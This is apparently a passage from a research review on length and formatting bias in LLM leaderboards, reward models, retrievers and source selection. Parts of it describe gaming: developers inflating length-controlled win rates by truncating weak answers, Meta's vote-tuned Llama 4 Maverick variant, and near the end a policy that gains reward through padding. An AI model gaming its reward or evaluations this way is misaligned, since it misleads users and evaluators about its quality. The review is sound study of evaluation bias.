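length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over instructions of sigmoid[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

The result estimates what the win rate would have been if both models had written answers of the same length. A model compared with itself still scores 50%.

To see how easily a developer could manipulate the benchmark, Dubois and colleagues asked the same models to be as concise as possible or as detailed as possible. The table shows how the correction changed each win rate, in percent:

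| Model | Concise (raw → controlled) | Ordinary (raw → controlled) | Detailed (raw → controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

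A one-sentence change to the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points. After the correction for length, it moved by about 10, and Mixtral's hardly moved. Dubois and colleagues report that the normalised spread across the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%. In percentage points, however, the benefit was uneven. Claude 2.1's range shrank only from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) likewise found that a model's controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers. Some of the remaining variation may be a failure of the correction, and some may be deserved, because an answer kept as short as possible can leave out things the user needed.

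The correction also creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's weak answers down to a few characters and leave its best ones intact. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and adjust the win rate upward. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. A penalty that keeps φ small reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

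Dubois and colleagues tested whether the correction brings the benchmark closer to what people want by comparing it with Chatbot Arena, a public website where users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Across 38 models, the correction raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. If the judge had valued length only as much as the voters did, correcting for length should have reduced the agreement. The improvement suggests that the judge gave length more weight than the voters did.

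Hu and colleagues found the opposite when they varied the instructions given to a single model. They collected human verdicts on GPT-4's answers under three prompts, one of which, "Quality Enhancement", asked for relevant, logical and richly detailed answers. The figures are again win rates in percent against GPT-4's ordinary answers:

| Prompt | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
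| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

The raw judge's scores were within about five points of people's on every row, while the corrected judge's differed by up to 24 points. People rated the concise answers even lower than the judge did.

Both results can be right. Answer length varies between models on a leaderboard partly for reasons that have little to do with quality, so correcting for length can improve the ranking. A single model told to be concise leaves material out, and a length correction that ignores the omission scores it too highly. Neither comparison shows whether the preference for length is justified, because both use human choices as the standard, and people may be biased towards length too.

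### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The people who run Chatbot Arena had to face that possibility directly, since their rankings consist of human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid[(β_A − β_B) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × lists + γ₃ × headings + γ₄ × bold]

The β terms are the two models' strengths, which determine the ranking. Each of the four style measures is a relative difference, (A − B) / (A + B), which LMSYS then rescales so that the measures are comparable. A 20-token gap therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40.

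Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. If two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has about a 56% chance of winning. The coefficients were 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent effect of lists overlapped with the effect of length.

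Suppose a model called Florid beats a model called Plain in 65% of votes. In the formula, 65% corresponds to a total of 0.62. Florid writes 600 tokens per answer and Plain writes 200, so the relative difference in length is 400/800, or 0.5. If the standard deviation across all votes is one third, Florid is 1.5 standard deviations longer. Let it also be one standard deviation ahead on lists, headings and bold type. With LMSYS's coefficients, style contributes:

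1.5 × 0.249 + 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 = 0.45

This leaves 0.62 − 0.45 = 0.17 for the difference in strength. Since sigmoid(0.17) is about 0.54, style control lowers Florid's figure from 65% to about 54%. The calculation is the same whether Florid's 400 extra tokens are padding, which would make 54% the fairer figure, or contain an explanation the users wanted, which would make 65% fairer.

Xu and colleagues proved that verdicts alone can't separate length from quality when each answer has its own quality and a fixed length. An arena provides a little more information, because every model writes thousands of answers of varying length. The coefficient for length therefore depends on whether a model wins more often when its answer is unusually long compared with its rival's. This accounts for the possibility that strong models tend to write more, but not for the possibility that a model's longer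 answers are also its more complete ones. LMSYS acknowledges this limitation and gives the example of a reasoning problem, where a step-by-step explanation can make the answer both longer and better.

Controlling for style changed the rankings substantially. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

### The French arena

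Zilinskas and colleagues have since used votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, to examine the same problem. They analysed 137,293 votes in French, with 116 models in the main analysis, and measured only the text on the screen when each user voted.

Bold type was the formatting feature most strongly linked with winning. An answer with one standard deviation more bold type than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance of winning to about 54%. When Zilinskas and colleagues also accounted for length and several measures of language, the figure for bold type fell to 11%, compared with 8% for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary.

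Some results are consistent with the view that voters reward length and formatting where they are useful. Extra length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6% among longer ones, as we would expect if the first extra sentences usually add the most valuable information. Code blocks helped in programming tasks and hurt in writing tasks. However, the task categories were crude, and a third of the prompts fell into "other".

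Bold type was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when the user voted after a single exchange, but only 7% higher odds after a longer conversation. Voters may rely on appearance until they have better evidence about the two models. But users decide whether to continue, so the longer conversations may also have covered different topics.

In the study, models that used more bold type, lists and headings tended to have higher ratings (r = 0.60). But the more a model formatted its answers, the more its rating fell after style control (r = −0.98).

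The first correlation would appear if voters like formatting for its own sake and so give undeserved votes to models that format heavily. It would also appear if voters care only about substance and the better models happen to organise their answers more clearly. The ratings can't serve as an independent measure of quality, because they come from the same votes that may be biased.

The second correlation follows almost entirely from how style control is calculated. It deducts points from a model in proportion to its formatting, so the models that format most must lose most. Deducting points for every letter in a model's name would produce an equally strong correlation with the length of the name. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore treat the correlation as confirmation that the adjustment works as designed, and say that it doesn't show whether the adjustment removed bias or quality.

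Comparing the rankings with tests that involve no voting is more informative. If style control mainly removed bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with such tests. It agreed slightly less well with all seven that Zilinskas and colleagues tried. For example, the correlation with a broad index of capabilities fell from 0.717 to 0.703 when they controlled for formatting, and to 0.635 when they also controlled for length and language. The samples were small (10 to 38 models), and none of the differences for formatting was statistically clear. A test of scientific knowledge also can't measure how helpful an explanation is. Still, the comparison doesn't support the assumption that a style-controlled ranking is more accurate.

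Developers have a lot at stake in whether a leaderboard controls for style. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. The capability index that Zilinskas and colleagues used had no matching score for either model, so it can't be used to check whether the new order is more accurate, though that order may look more sensible to people who already thought GPT-5.3 was stronger.

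### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's attempt to please voters on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) became public in April 2025. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised an LMArena score of 1417, but that score came from an "experimental chat version". According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the experimental version ranked second, and users soon noticed that the public model lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style.

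LMArena responded in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, promised to test the downloadable version and tightened its rules. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental model's answers in these contests were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. Neowin reported that the unmodified version later ranked below months-old rivals. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules had not specifically forbidden customised models.

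The case is good evidence that a developer can tune a model to win votes, but weaker evidence that the votes were mistaken, because the two versions may have differed in more than style and some users may have enjoyed the chattier one. The clearer harm was to people who chose the downloadable model because of the other version's score.

In *Sentiment Control*, LMArena added emoji and emotional tone to the style terms, and the experimental Maverick dropped in rank. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, possibly because some users had asked the models to make fun of them. For such requests, tone is part of the content, so correcting for it also discounts some of what the user asked for.

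The site, now called Arena, still uses style control, which its *FAQ* describes as an extension of the Bradley-Terry ratings. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, however, the ranking of models that search the web has used ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings by default since August 2025, because style affects votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena added terms for two other biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model listed publicly before its release must be identical to the one the developer later releases, or Arena removes it.

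Other arenas have adopted similar corrections. Compar:IA applies style control by default, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also adjusts for loading time. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which seems right because the size of the gap is informative even when nobody knows which ranking is more accurate.

### Varying presentation at random

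More votes of the same kind won't resolve the matter, because each answer's formatting comes from the model that wrote it. An arena could instead run an experiment, displaying each answer at random either with its Markdown or as plain text. The formatted and unformatted answers would then be equally good on average, so any difference in votes would be due to the formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for them in 2026. Soumik's comparison of Markdown and plain answers used this design on a small scale, with only two human annotators.

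Zilinskas and colleagues predict that if voters in such a trial use headings and bold type to find their way around an unfamiliar answer, the formatting should change more votes after a single exchange than in a long conversation. They suggest recording how long people look at each answer and how they scroll, to check whether the formatting guides their attention.

Votes alone would still not be enough to show bias, because people may prefer the formatted version for being easier to use. The trial would also need to test whether readers of that version find a particular fact faster or remember more of the answer. It should also include some wrong answers, because formatting that helps readers ought to make errors easier to notice. If formatting gets as many extra votes for wrong answers as for right ones, it is misleading people.

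Testing the effect of length needs a slightly different design. Voters could see one of three versions of an answer: a short one, the same answer padded to twice the length, or an equally long one that uses the extra space for relevant facts. If voters preferred the padded version to the short one, that would be length bias. Comparing the two long versions would measure how much voters value the added information.

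## Do models believe longer or better-structured source material more readily?

When two sources disagreed, the models Liu and colleagues tested usually followed prose over tables, and a source with many facts over one with few. Several other studies suggest that style matters less than whether a source addresses the question and contains the answer.

### Conflicting claims in different formats

Liu and colleagues started from ConflictBank, a public collection in which each entry has a factual claim and three counterclaims, all with a passage of evidence. They drew 4,000 entries at random and paired every factual claim with each of its counterclaims, which gave 12,000 contradictions. In one entry, the politician Marie-France de Rose sits in the European Parliament according to one passage and is a provincial deputy in Barcelona according to another.

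GPT-4o-mini then converted the evidence so that the two sides appeared in different formats, chosen at random from four: the original prose, a table, an infobox (the panel of labelled facts beside a Wikipedia article) and a knowledge graph. Liu and colleagues checked 600 conversions by hand and found that 592 kept the key facts and 596 followed the syntax of the new format.

A model that could already answer a question might ignore both sources. The researchers therefore asked each model each question 16 times without sources, and dropped the question if the model gave the factual claim even once. For the remaining questions, they gave the model both sources in random order and asked for a concise answer. GPT-4o-mini then classified the answer as supporting one claim, the other or both, and its labels matched human labels in 599 of 600 checks.

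The ten models were GPT-4o-mini and nine open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and GLM families. Two measures summarise their answers:

dual coverage rate = answers that give both claims / all answers

format preference ratio = answers that give only format A's claim / answers that give only one claim

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, each with two sources, one in prose and one in a table. It mentions both sources' claims in 20 answers, follows only the prose in 120 and only the table in 60. The dual coverage rate is 20/200, or 10%. The format preference ratio for tables is 60/180, or 0.33, where 0.5 would mean that neither format had an advantage.

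When the two sources were in different formats, the models rarely mentioned both claims. The dual coverage rate ranged from 3% in GLM-4-9B to 24% in Gemma-2-27B, and larger Qwen models did no better than smaller ones. When both sources were in prose, the rates for GLM-4-9B and Gemma-2-27B were 11% and 44%. The request for a concise answer probably lowered all these rates, but it can't explain why they were so much lower for mixed formats.

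A difference in the amount of detail might explain part of it. Across the ten models combined, answers mentioned both claims in 24% of cases when the sources were an infobox and a table, but in 8% when they were an infobox and prose. Infoboxes and tables are both short lists of facts, while the prose passages run to several hundred words. A model may overlook a short source next to a long one regardless of format.

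### Prose beats tables

Liu and colleagues compared structured sources with prose in two experiments, and the two gave different rankings. In the general comparison, the converting model could keep as many facts as it liked. In the matched comparison, the structured source and the prose had the same facts. The table shows the format preference ratio for each structured format against prose, averaged over the ten models:

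| Format | General comparison | Matched facts |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | 0.51 | 0.336 |
| Infobox | 0.29 | 0.235 |
| Table | 0.27 | 0.398 |

With matched facts, prose beat every structured format. Tables came closest, winning about 40% of the one-sided answers. These results do not support the idea that a model accepts information more readily because it is in a table. Most LLM judges, by contrast, preferred answers with headings and lists, although a data table departs from prose much more than a bulleted answer does.

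In the general comparison, knowledge graphs were about level with prose, and half of the models slightly favoured the graphs. The most likely reason for the change in ranking is that the graphs in that comparison held more facts. The instructions for making a graph were to include all the factual relationships in the passage, while those for tables and infoboxes emphasised the core or key facts. In Liu and colleagues' worked examples, a passage about de Rose became a graph of ten statements, and another passage became a table with one row of four cells.

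In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed the number of entries in the knowledge graph. Among one-sided answers, 33% favored the graph over prose when it had four entries, and 47% did when it had twelve. The general ranking therefore partly reflects how much information each conversion kept.

The prose may also have been more persuasive. The passage that places de Rose in the European Parliament cites official sources, quotes two politicians who praise her, and concludes that the evidence "overwhelmingly supports the claim". The knowledge graph made from it omits the endorsements and the conclusion. A model that gave weight to corroboration would prefer this prose even if format had no effect on it. Matching the facts helps, but prose can still state them more emphatically than a table can.

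### More entries and cleaner structure

Liu and colleagues studied the amount of information separately by setting sources in the same format against each other. Pooled across models, 61% of one-sided answers for knowledge graphs favored a source with twelve entries over one with four, as did 67% for tables and infoboxes. Both sources stated the disputed claim, so the extra entries were mostly about other things.

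This is the closest the experiment comes to testing length. But the extra entries were distinct facts, and in practice a source with more facts may well be better informed. The result therefore doesn't show that a model would believe a source more because it repeats itself or uses more words.

The researchers also damaged the structure of some sources while leaving the facts alone. They replaced the brackets, colons and separators that define a table, infobox or graph with other characters or blanks, giving each a 45% or 90% chance of being replaced. They report that models consistently favoured the clean version, but the effect in their counts is small. Models chose the clean source over the more heavily damaged one in about 56% of one-sided answers for infoboxes, 54% for tables and 48% for knowledge graphs, where the damaged version did slightly better.

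Damaging the table made a similarly modest difference when the opposing source was prose. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the share of one-sided answers that followed the table fell from 39% to 34% when the table was heavily damaged. These tests therefore show at most a slight advantage for a "well-structured" source, where "well-structured" means only that its syntax is intact.

### Rebalancing attention

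As a model writes each word or piece of a word, it gives every earlier piece of text a weight, called attention. Pieces with larger weights contribute more to what comes next. Liu and colleagues measured how much attention three of the models, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave to each source.

The dual coverage rate tended to be lower when the gap in attention was larger, with correlations of −0.31, −0.37 and −0.54. However, each correlation can be reproduced from the published averages using just six points, one for each pair of formats, and with so few points none can be distinguished from chance. Surprisingly, in 82% of cases the models favoured the source that had received less attention.

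An intervention gives better evidence than these correlations. At every step, Liu and colleagues rescaled the attention so that both sources received the same total:

new weight = old weight × (average of the two sources' totals / this source's total)

Suppose the words of a table together receive 0.30 of the attention and the words of a prose passage receive 0.10. The average is 0.20, so the method multiplies every weight in the table by two-thirds and every weight in the prose by two, which gives each source 0.20. The words within each source keep their relative importance, and the rest of the prompt is unaffected.

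After rebalancing, the dual coverage rate rose from 8.5% to 13.9% in Qwen3-8B, from 29.4% to 36.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.0% to 6.9% in Mistral-7B. The models' one-sided answers still split between the formats much as before. Qwen3-8B followed the table over the prose in 30% of these answers before rebalancing and 27% after. The method can help a model report that its sources disagree, but it doesn't correct the preference for one format. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which users of closed models don't have.

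Liu and colleagues suggest repairing damaged sources and converting them all to one format beforehand, which is simpler and works with any model. The higher dual coverage rate for pairs of prose sources supports conversion, but they did not test whether it makes answers more accurate, and 8 of the 600 conversions they checked lost or distorted facts. Since heavy damage changed few decisions, repairing broken syntax would probably matter less than using a single format.

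### Relevance counts for more than style

Earlier research with ordinary web pages found little sign that longer or more polished prose persuades models. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find passages on each side. A model read one passage for "yes" and one for "no", then answered the question. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer.

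Wan and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2 Chat. In all five, a passage's win rate did not depend on how many different words it used or how easy it was to read. In every model except GPT-4, the win rate depended strongly on how closely the passage's meaning matched the question.

They then had another model edit the passages supporting "yes" and compared the effects with the effect of a trivial edit, adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding information or scientific references, or making the text sound more objective, had little effect or lowered the win rate. Opening with a statement that the passage was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although the statement contained no evidence.

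It is reasonable to look for relevance in a source, but publishers can easily fake a label that marks a page as relevant. In this test, repeating the user's question would have done more to sway a model than making the page longer or better referenced.

The study provides little evidence about large differences in length or about layout. Wan and colleagues kept only plain text from each page, in a window of at most 512 tokens, and the passages averaged 365 words. A model might still favour a ten-page report over a paragraph, or a page with clear headings over one without.

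They also asked Llama-2 Chat and other models to rate how convincing each passage was on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings had little connection with which passages the models' answers agreed with, so asking a model to rate a source is a poor substitute for checking which source its answers follow.

### Complete passages and model-written ones

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, found that the models they tested strongly preferred text written by language models. They gave each model a question with two passages, one written by a language model and one retrieved from Wikipedia. Only one led to the right answer. Since model-written passages are usually longer, the researchers asked for shorter ones until the average lengths differed by less than 3%.

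On the Natural Questions dataset, GPT-4 answered correctly 91% of the time when the model-written passage was right, but 18% when the Wikipedia passage was right. GPT-3.5 and two Llama-2 models also favoured the model-written passages. The preference was about as strong when the passage's answer differed from the one the model had given without a passage, so agreement with the model's own answer doesn't fully explain it.

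Tan and colleagues identified two other causes. One was that model-written passages resembled the question more closely. The preference for them grew with this difference, which agrees with Wan and colleagues' finding about relevance. The other was completeness. Search systems commonly cut articles into pieces of about 100 words, so a Wikipedia passage could start or stop mid-explanation, whereas the model had written its passage as a whole.

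To test the effect of completeness, they had the models write longer passages and cut those to about the same length as the Wikipedia ones. They kept only questions for which the whole and cut versions were about equally similar to the question. GPT-3.5 followed the model-written passage in about 88% of one-sided answers when it was whole and 74% when it was cut. For Llama-2-13B, the figures were 80% and 63%. It made little difference whether the cut fell at the end of a sentence or inside one.

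This result is better evidence than the damaged-punctuation test that well-formed sources have an advantage, because the effect is larger. The models responded to whether an explanation was complete rather than whether it looked tidy. Complete explanations are often more useful, but the models relied on them too much, following complete passages even when the answers in them were wrong.

### Does the answer survive?

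A more recent experiment suggests that some apparent preferences for style come from differences in content. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. They took 2,391 questions, each with five Wikipedia pages, at least one of which contained the answer. They presented the same pages in their original form and in thirteen rewritten or shortened versions.

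For each version they measured answer retention, the share of answer-bearing pages that still supported the right answer after the change. The results for Qwen 3.5 9B illustrate the pattern:

| Version of the pages | Length, relative to original | Answer retention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 98.6% | 81.3% |
| Paraphrase | 105% | 99.2% | 81.2% |
| Bulleted list of facts | 121% | 98.6% | 79.8% |
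| Words pruned until the text is incoherent | 47% | 98.5% | 79.0% |
| Summary written for the question | 1.7% | 95.2% | 80.8% |
| Snippet around the sentence with the best keyword match | 3.6% | 52.8% | 60.7% |

The bulleted version was a fifth longer than the original and more visibly structured, but the model was no more accurate with it. Accuracy also didn't fall much when another model summarized the pages in less than a fiftieth of their length, because the summaries usually included the answer. The keyword snippets were twice as long as those summaries but left out the answer for almost half of the pages.

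Qwen's apparent preference for model-written text disappeared once Ross and colleagues compared versions that kept the answer about equally often. Its accuracy averaged about 80% with the eight model-written versions and 72% with the five that simpler software had cut from the originals, but three of those five had lost the answer in 18% to 47% of the pages. The other two kept it in at least 97%, and Qwen's accuracy with them was within about two points of its accuracy with a model-written summary that kept the answer about as often.

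They also found that the models did not favor text from their own family. All four, including the one Llama model, did better with summaries by Google's Gemma than with summaries by Meta's Llama. Gemma's summaries were longer and kept more of the answers.

This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' result, because the experiments measured different things. Ross and colleagues tested whether a model could find an answer, without giving it two sources that contradicted each other. A model might read bullets and prose equally well and still favour the prose when they conflict. However, Ross and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that found no preference for model-written text in fact-centred tasks, where accuracy determined which content shaped the answer. It is therefore uncertain how general Tan and colleagues' finding is.

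The researchers also couldn't set retention directly, so it varied as a by-product of each method. One of their four models, Mistral-Nemo, behaved differently. Its accuracy rose from 73.9% with the original pages to 77.9% with Gemma's summaries, even though the summaries had lost a few answers. It scored 84.8% when given one copy of the page with the answer but 80.8% when given five, while Qwen's score barely changed.

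### Search systems that prefer short passages

A language model can only weigh the sources it receives, and a separate program called a retriever usually selects them. A dense retriever turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers best match the question's. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* that dense retrievers favour short passages.

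In one test, Fayyaz and colleagues paired each of 250 questions with two documents. One was a single sentence containing the answer, and the other was the same sentence followed by the rest of its article. The retrievers scored the single sentence higher. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this to the way a retriever compresses a whole document into one list of numbers, so that unrelated sentences dilute the one with the answer. Scores did rise, however, when the added text repeated the name of the person or thing in the question.

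Combining several of these weaknesses produced severe errors. Fayyaz and colleagues wrote a short document that repeated the name but lacked the answer, and compared it with one that had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Each of the eight retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. The second document was unusually cluttered, so the figure doesn't represent ordinary searches, but it shows how a deliberately constructed page could get past the search step. When the researchers added a false answer to the short document, GPT-4o models that read it were less accurate than when they had no document.

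Retrievers can also learn to favour model-written text when they are trained on human relevance labels. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, took three retrievers that had not learned from such labels and trained them on MS MARCO, a large set of questions with passages that annotators had marked as relevant. They compared the top five search results before and after this training, using collections that contained human-written passages and model-written versions with the same meaning.

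The score is the human-written share of the top five results minus the model-written share, with higher-ranked results given more weight. On MS MARCO, one retriever's score fell from +0.280 to +0.012, which nearly eliminated its preference for human-written text. Another's fell from +0.384 to −0.053, a slight preference for model-written text. The score moved towards model-written text in 34 of the 42 combinations of three retrievers and fourteen datasets.

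Huang and colleagues trace the change to fluency. Passages marked as relevant tended to be more predictable to a language model than the rest of the collection, and so did model-written passages, so a retriever that learned to look for relevant passages would also favour model-written ones. Retrievers trained on relevance labels still favoured model-written passages after the researchers had made those passages the longer ones, so length didn't determine the direction of the preference.

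These programs aren't chatbots, and their preferences can't be assumed to apply to the models that write answers. They still matter because they select the documents those models receive. If a retriever drops a long, careful document in favour of a short one, the answering model receives only the short one.

### Extra words in an instruction

Adding words can also make a model less accurate. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) added "without generating unrelated text", a phrase that shouldn't change the task, to an ordinary instruction to answer a question. They also tried synonyms for "unrelated" and other nouns in place of "text". They tested models from the FLAN family, an early instruction-tuned line.

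FLAN-UL2, the largest of the three models tested, scored 53.1% on a broad multiple-choice exam with the plain instruction. Its average fell to 48.8% with synonyms for "unrelated" and to 33.3% with nouns common in its training instructions, such as "summaries" or "questions".

The number of words can't explain this. Ending the phrase with "answers" lowered scores by about one percentage point on average, while ending it with "questions" lowered them by 35. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the models had come to rely too heavily on particular words in their training instructions. They scored answers by exact match, though, so part of the drop could come from correct answers in an unexpected form. The experiment is a reason not to assume that extra words are harmless, but it tested instructions, so it provides little evidence about how a model weighs a long source against a short one.

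### Comparisons with base models and frontier models

Liu and colleagues tested ten models, all instruction-tuned, so their experiment can't show that instruction tuning produced the preference for prose. They suspect the preference comes from earlier training on raw text, which is mostly prose. Testing this would require giving the same conflicting sources to a model before and after instruction tuning. An untuned model may not answer reliably, but researchers could compare the probabilities it assigns to the two possible answers, as Wan and colleagues did with their open models. Huang and colleagues made a similar before-and-after comparison, but only for retrievers and a different form of training.

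Liu and colleagues also did not test the frontier models of 2026. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the four models that Ross and colleagues used had between 8 and 12 billion. Stronger models may be better at noticing that two sources conflict, but the Qwen models did not improve with size, which is a reason not to assume so.

None of these experiments tests verbosity directly either. A direct test would set a concise source against an opposing source in two versions, one equally concise and one padded without new facts. Researchers could run this test on ConflictBank with little change to Liu and colleagues' method.

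## Where does the preference come from?

Some of the preference comes from people. In 2020, OpenAI trained models to write summaries that people would prefer. The people it hired to compare summaries tended to choose longer ones, and the reward model favoured length even more strongly. Developers have also deliberately trained models to give long answers, and models' habit of formatting may come partly from the web text they are trained on before anyone rates their answers.

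*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes an OpenAI project that used Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. To limit the influence of length, the researchers kept only posts whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. After RLHF, the models wrote longer summaries than the Reddit users had, because raters preferred longer ones.

Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length in much the same way that length-controlled AlpacaEval later did. The correction lowered the largest model's win rate against human-written summaries by about five points, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

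The raters may have been right to prefer the longer summaries, but the reward model's bias toward length is harder to justify. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then checked whether the reward model and a second group of people rated the edited versions higher. When the edit made the summary longer, both the model and the people favored it 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, the people favored it 76% of the time and the model only 66% (63% elsewhere in the paper). The model also scored a post's title repeated twice above the title alone in about four cases out of ten.

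Raters' preferences depend partly on what they are asked. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), raters treated each summary's actual length as its budget and judged which summary used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings.

Without such instructions, length still matters to people. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people, who had first said how much they valued seven qualities, such as factual accuracy. Features the survey never mentioned, including length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as textual measures of the seven qualities. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight, so a reward model that uses one score to fit everyone's choices will suit some people badly.

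None of this shows that the raters were wrong. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had raters compare better and worse outputs, then rewrote the worse ones to reverse which was longer. It estimates that length was associated with about two-thirds of the raters' above-chance preference for the better output, but warns that length and quality may be inseparable. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), 31% of the raters' written reasons contained words related to verbosity, counting both complaints and praise.

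### A length preference from raters who don't have one

A reward model can learn to score longer answers higher even if its raters don't care about length. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair is 100 words longer. The longer answer contains an extra useful fact in 75 pairs, and the shorter answer contains one in the other 25. The raters ignore length and choose the answer with the extra fact 80% of the time. The longer answer therefore wins 60 of the 75 pairs and 5 of the 25, or 65 in total.

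Now fit the simplest possible reward, r = w × length, with length in hundreds of words. The difference in reward is w in every pair, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the longer answer a sigmoid(w) chance of winning. Training looks for the w that makes the raters' choices most probable, which means maximising

65 × log sigmoid(w) + 35 × log(1 − sigmoid(w))

The maximum is at sigmoid(w) = 0.65, which gives w = ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62. Every extra hundred words raises the reward by 0.62, whatever they contain.

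A reward model that also counted useful facts would avoid this mistake. Let r = w × length + v × facts. In the 75 pairs where the longer answer has the extra fact, it wins 80% of the time, so w + v = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. In the other 25, the longer answer wins 20% of the time, so w − v = −1.39. Solving these gives v = 1.39 and w = 0, so length itself adds nothing to the reward.

Real reward models can't recognise useful content perfectly. Suppose this one misidentifies the answer with the extra fact in a fifth of the pairs of each kind. It assigns the fact to the longer answer in 65 pairs, 49 of which the longer answer wins, and to the shorter answer in 35 pairs, 16 of which the longer answer wins. Then w + v = ln(49/16) = 1.12 and w − v = ln(16/19) = −0.17, so w = 0.47 and v = 0.65. A moderate error rate therefore restores three-quarters of the length preference.

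Rewarding length is a sensible way to predict the raters' choices, because the longer answer in these pairs is usually better. But a policy trained against this reward can gain 0.47 by adding a hundred words of padding, which is much easier than finding another useful fact.

### How much of the gain was length?

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how far this happened in practice. They trained Llama-7B, a small open model, on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by users' upvotes. In RLCD, a model wrote both replies in each pair, one from a prompt designed to make it worse. For each set, they fitted a reward model and then used it to train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

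The answers grew longer in all three cases. One WebGPT question was why adults don't roll off the bed. Before PPO, the model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it wrote seven sentences, mentioning medical conditions and lifestyle changes and concluding that staying on the bed was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Any gain within a band must come from something other than a large change in length.

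They also replaced the learned reward with one that measured only length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens gets a reward of 1 and an answer of 78 tokens gets 0.5, regardless of quality. The win rates in the table are against the model before PPO.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before → after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
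| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
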